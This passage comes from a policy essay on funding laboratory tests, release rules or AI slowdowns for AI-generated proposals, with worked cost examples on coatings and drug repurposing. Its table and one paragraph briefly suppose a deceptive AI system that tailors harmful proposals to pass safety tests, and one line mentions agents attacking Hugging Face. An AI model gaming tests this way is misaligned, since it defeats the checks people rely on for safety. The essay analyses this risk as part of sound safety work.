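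A funder can start without building anything, which is the best reply to the complaint about speed. Ginkgo already sells automated experiments, and many simpler tests need only a chemist with ordinary equipment. Large projects can sometimes move fast too. According to IFP, Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, helped produce a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. But it had exceptional political support in the middle of a pandemic, so funders shouldn't plan on a laboratory programme matching that speed.

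Restrictions can be slow as well, since laws and international agreements take time. A pause also achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare. Buterin values a one- or two-year pause because people could work as urgently as they do in wartime. Training specialists and developing new tests would be sensible uses of that time. Without that work, the laboratories would have the same shortage when the pause ended.

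### How the options compare

The answer depends on which restriction a funder has in mind, so the table separates release rules from a slowdown in AI development.

| | Paying for tests | Release rule | Slowing AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks with existing equipment, years for a new laboratory | Perhaps months for an insurer, often years for a law | Days for one company, probably years for a treaty |
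| Main cost | Money for equipment and staff | Good proposals wait for tests | Benefits of better AI arrive later |
| Reversibility | Easy to stop paying, but impossible to take back published data | Harder once companies profit from the rule | Easy for one company, harder for a treaty |
| International agreement | Not needed | Not needed at home, but useful against online sales | Needed if rivals would otherwise catch up |
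| Dual use | Equipment and data can also help people cause harm | Adds little risk of its own | Delays harmful and beneficial uses alike |
| Deceptive AI system | Fails if the system can predict the tests | Fails in the same way | Limits future systems, but leaves existing ones running |

Suppose again that 16 of the 80 proposals are harmful, a test catches 80% of harmful ones, and people drop any proposal that fails. Testing the 30 proposals that laboratories can't currently reach would prevent 4.8 harmful uses a month. At $50,000 a test, this would cost $1.5 million a month, or about $310,000 for each harmful use prevented.

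A release rule without any new tests would prevent six harmful uses a month but delay 24 good proposals, or four for each harmful use prevented. Paying for tests is therefore cheaper if delaying a good proposal costs society more than about $78,000. Delaying a cancer drug could easily cost more than that, though delaying a printer ink might not. The laboratories would never catch up under the rule, so many of the good proposals would wait indefinitely.

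Restrictions can outlive their usefulness because somebody profits from them. Sandberg reports that Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. A company that has paid for an expensive fire test has a similar reason to defend the rule requiring it against cheaper competitors. Legislators could make the rule expire after five years unless they vote to renew it. Even then, some of the damage may last. American secrecy orders on patents continued to reduce invention after the government lifted them.

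A deceptive AI system would weaken both testing and release rules. If it designed its proposals to pass, a test might catch only 20% of the harmful ones instead of 80%. Laboratories that tested all 80 proposals would then let through about 13 of the 16 harmful ones, and under a release rule, those 13 would be certified as safe to use. A ban on a whole category, such as AI-designed viruses, doesn't depend on anyone detecting the deception, but it also blocks the harmless members of the category.

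### Compared with other safety spending

A funder could instead pay people to evaluate the AI systems themselves. One finding about a model can affect everything it produces, whereas a laboratory test usually covers a single proposal.

Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and might lead the developer to fix a flaw that causes a quarter of the system's harmful proposals. In the earlier example, where laboratories test 50 of the 80 proposals at random, people use eight harmful ones a month. The fix would prevent two of those a month, or 24 a year. The same $2 million would pay for 40 extra tests at $50,000 each, which would stop about six harmful proposals. The evaluation prevents more harm if it has a better than 27% chance of leading to the fix. But if staff could pick proposals three times as likely to be harmful, the 40 tests would stop about 19, and the evaluation would need a better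 than 80% chance.

These numbers are invented, and a funder will need better ones. Sandberg lists the conditions under which differential development tends to work but does not estimate how much harm a given sum would prevent. The most important unknowns are how often proposals are harmful, how many people act on them, and how often a bad result changes what people do. A funder could estimate all three for one kind of product in a pilot with a few dozen tests.

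Evaluations and laboratory tests also address different dangers. Testing a catalyst would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents might attack Hugging Face. An evaluation for deception would probably miss an honest mistake about whether a coating burns. A funder who worries mostly about AI systems with aims of their own should pay for evaluations first, while one who worries about companies and doctors trusting wrong answers has more reason to pay for tests.

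Existing government funding is another reason for philanthropists to pay for tests rather than machines. NSF's network of cloud laboratories alone will cost an average of $95 million a year. That is almost as much as the funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment, which IFP puts at roughly $100 million a year, though this figure dates from around 2025 and may now be too low.

Waiting can also save money. IFP warns against spending heavily on a defence that AI may soon make much cheaper. Its example is formally verifying all the software in critical infrastructure, which means proving mathematically that the software works as intended. This would be extremely expensive today but might become affordable as AI improves. IFP would rather track AI progress and prepare to deploy such defences quickly. A laboratory funder could similarly sign contracts for future testing time instead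 of buying machines that may soon be obsolete.

### Combining capacity with a release rule

Fire-resistant coatings are a favourable case for combining extra tests with a release rule. Suppose companies propose 240 coatings a year, of which 48 are flammable, and laboratories can test 120 chosen at random. A test catches 80% of flammable coatings and never rejects a safe one. Without a release rule, builders use untested coatings and ignore a quarter of failed tests. Extra capacity would let laboratories test all 240.

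| Policy | Flammable coatings used a year | Safe coatings held up a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34 | 0 |
| Extra capacity only | 19 | 0 |
| Release rule only | 5 | 96 |
| Both | 10 | 0 |

Adding capacity to the rule lets through about five more flammable coatings but releases 96 more safe ones. If a flammable coating causes $10 million of damage and a safe one is worth $2 million, as in earlier examples, the extra flammable coatings cost $48 million and the extra safe ones are worth $192 million. The 120 extra tests cost $6 million at $50,000 each. The combination is clearly better on these figures, but it would be worse than the rule alone if a flammable coating caused more than about $39 million of damage.

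The rule also helps when proposals grow faster than expected. Coatings that laboratories hadn't yet tested would wait in a queue. The delay would be inconvenient, but it would avoid the fire risk of builders using untested coatings in homes. If each company had to pay $50,000 into a common testing fund with every submission, funding for tests would grow as fast as the number of coatings. Laboratories would still need time to hire staff, but they would no longer depend on a one-off grant.

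New uses for approved drugs are a much harder case. Suppose AI systems suggest 50 uses a year that doctors are willing to try, ten of them are harmful, and each trial costs $10 million and takes three years. A funder with $50 million a year can test five of the 50 uses, and on average one of those five will be harmful. The other nine harmful uses never get a trial, and doctors may have prescribed the tenth for three years before they see the result.

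A release rule would be hard to enforce because thousands of doctors decide separately, the drugs are already in pharmacies, and some patients have no other hope. If half the doctors obeyed, the rule would prevent about half the harm, but also half the good that the other 40 uses might do. With money for only five trials a year, most of those uses would stay blocked.

Regulators could improve on this by applying the rule only to the most dangerous uses and letting patients take the drug if they join a trial. If 2,000 patients a year want the drug and a trial needs 400, researchers could in principle recruit them in about ten weeks. The trial would still take years to show whether patients live longer. Patients who don't want to risk getting a placebo would also have a reason to look for a doctor who ignores the rule.
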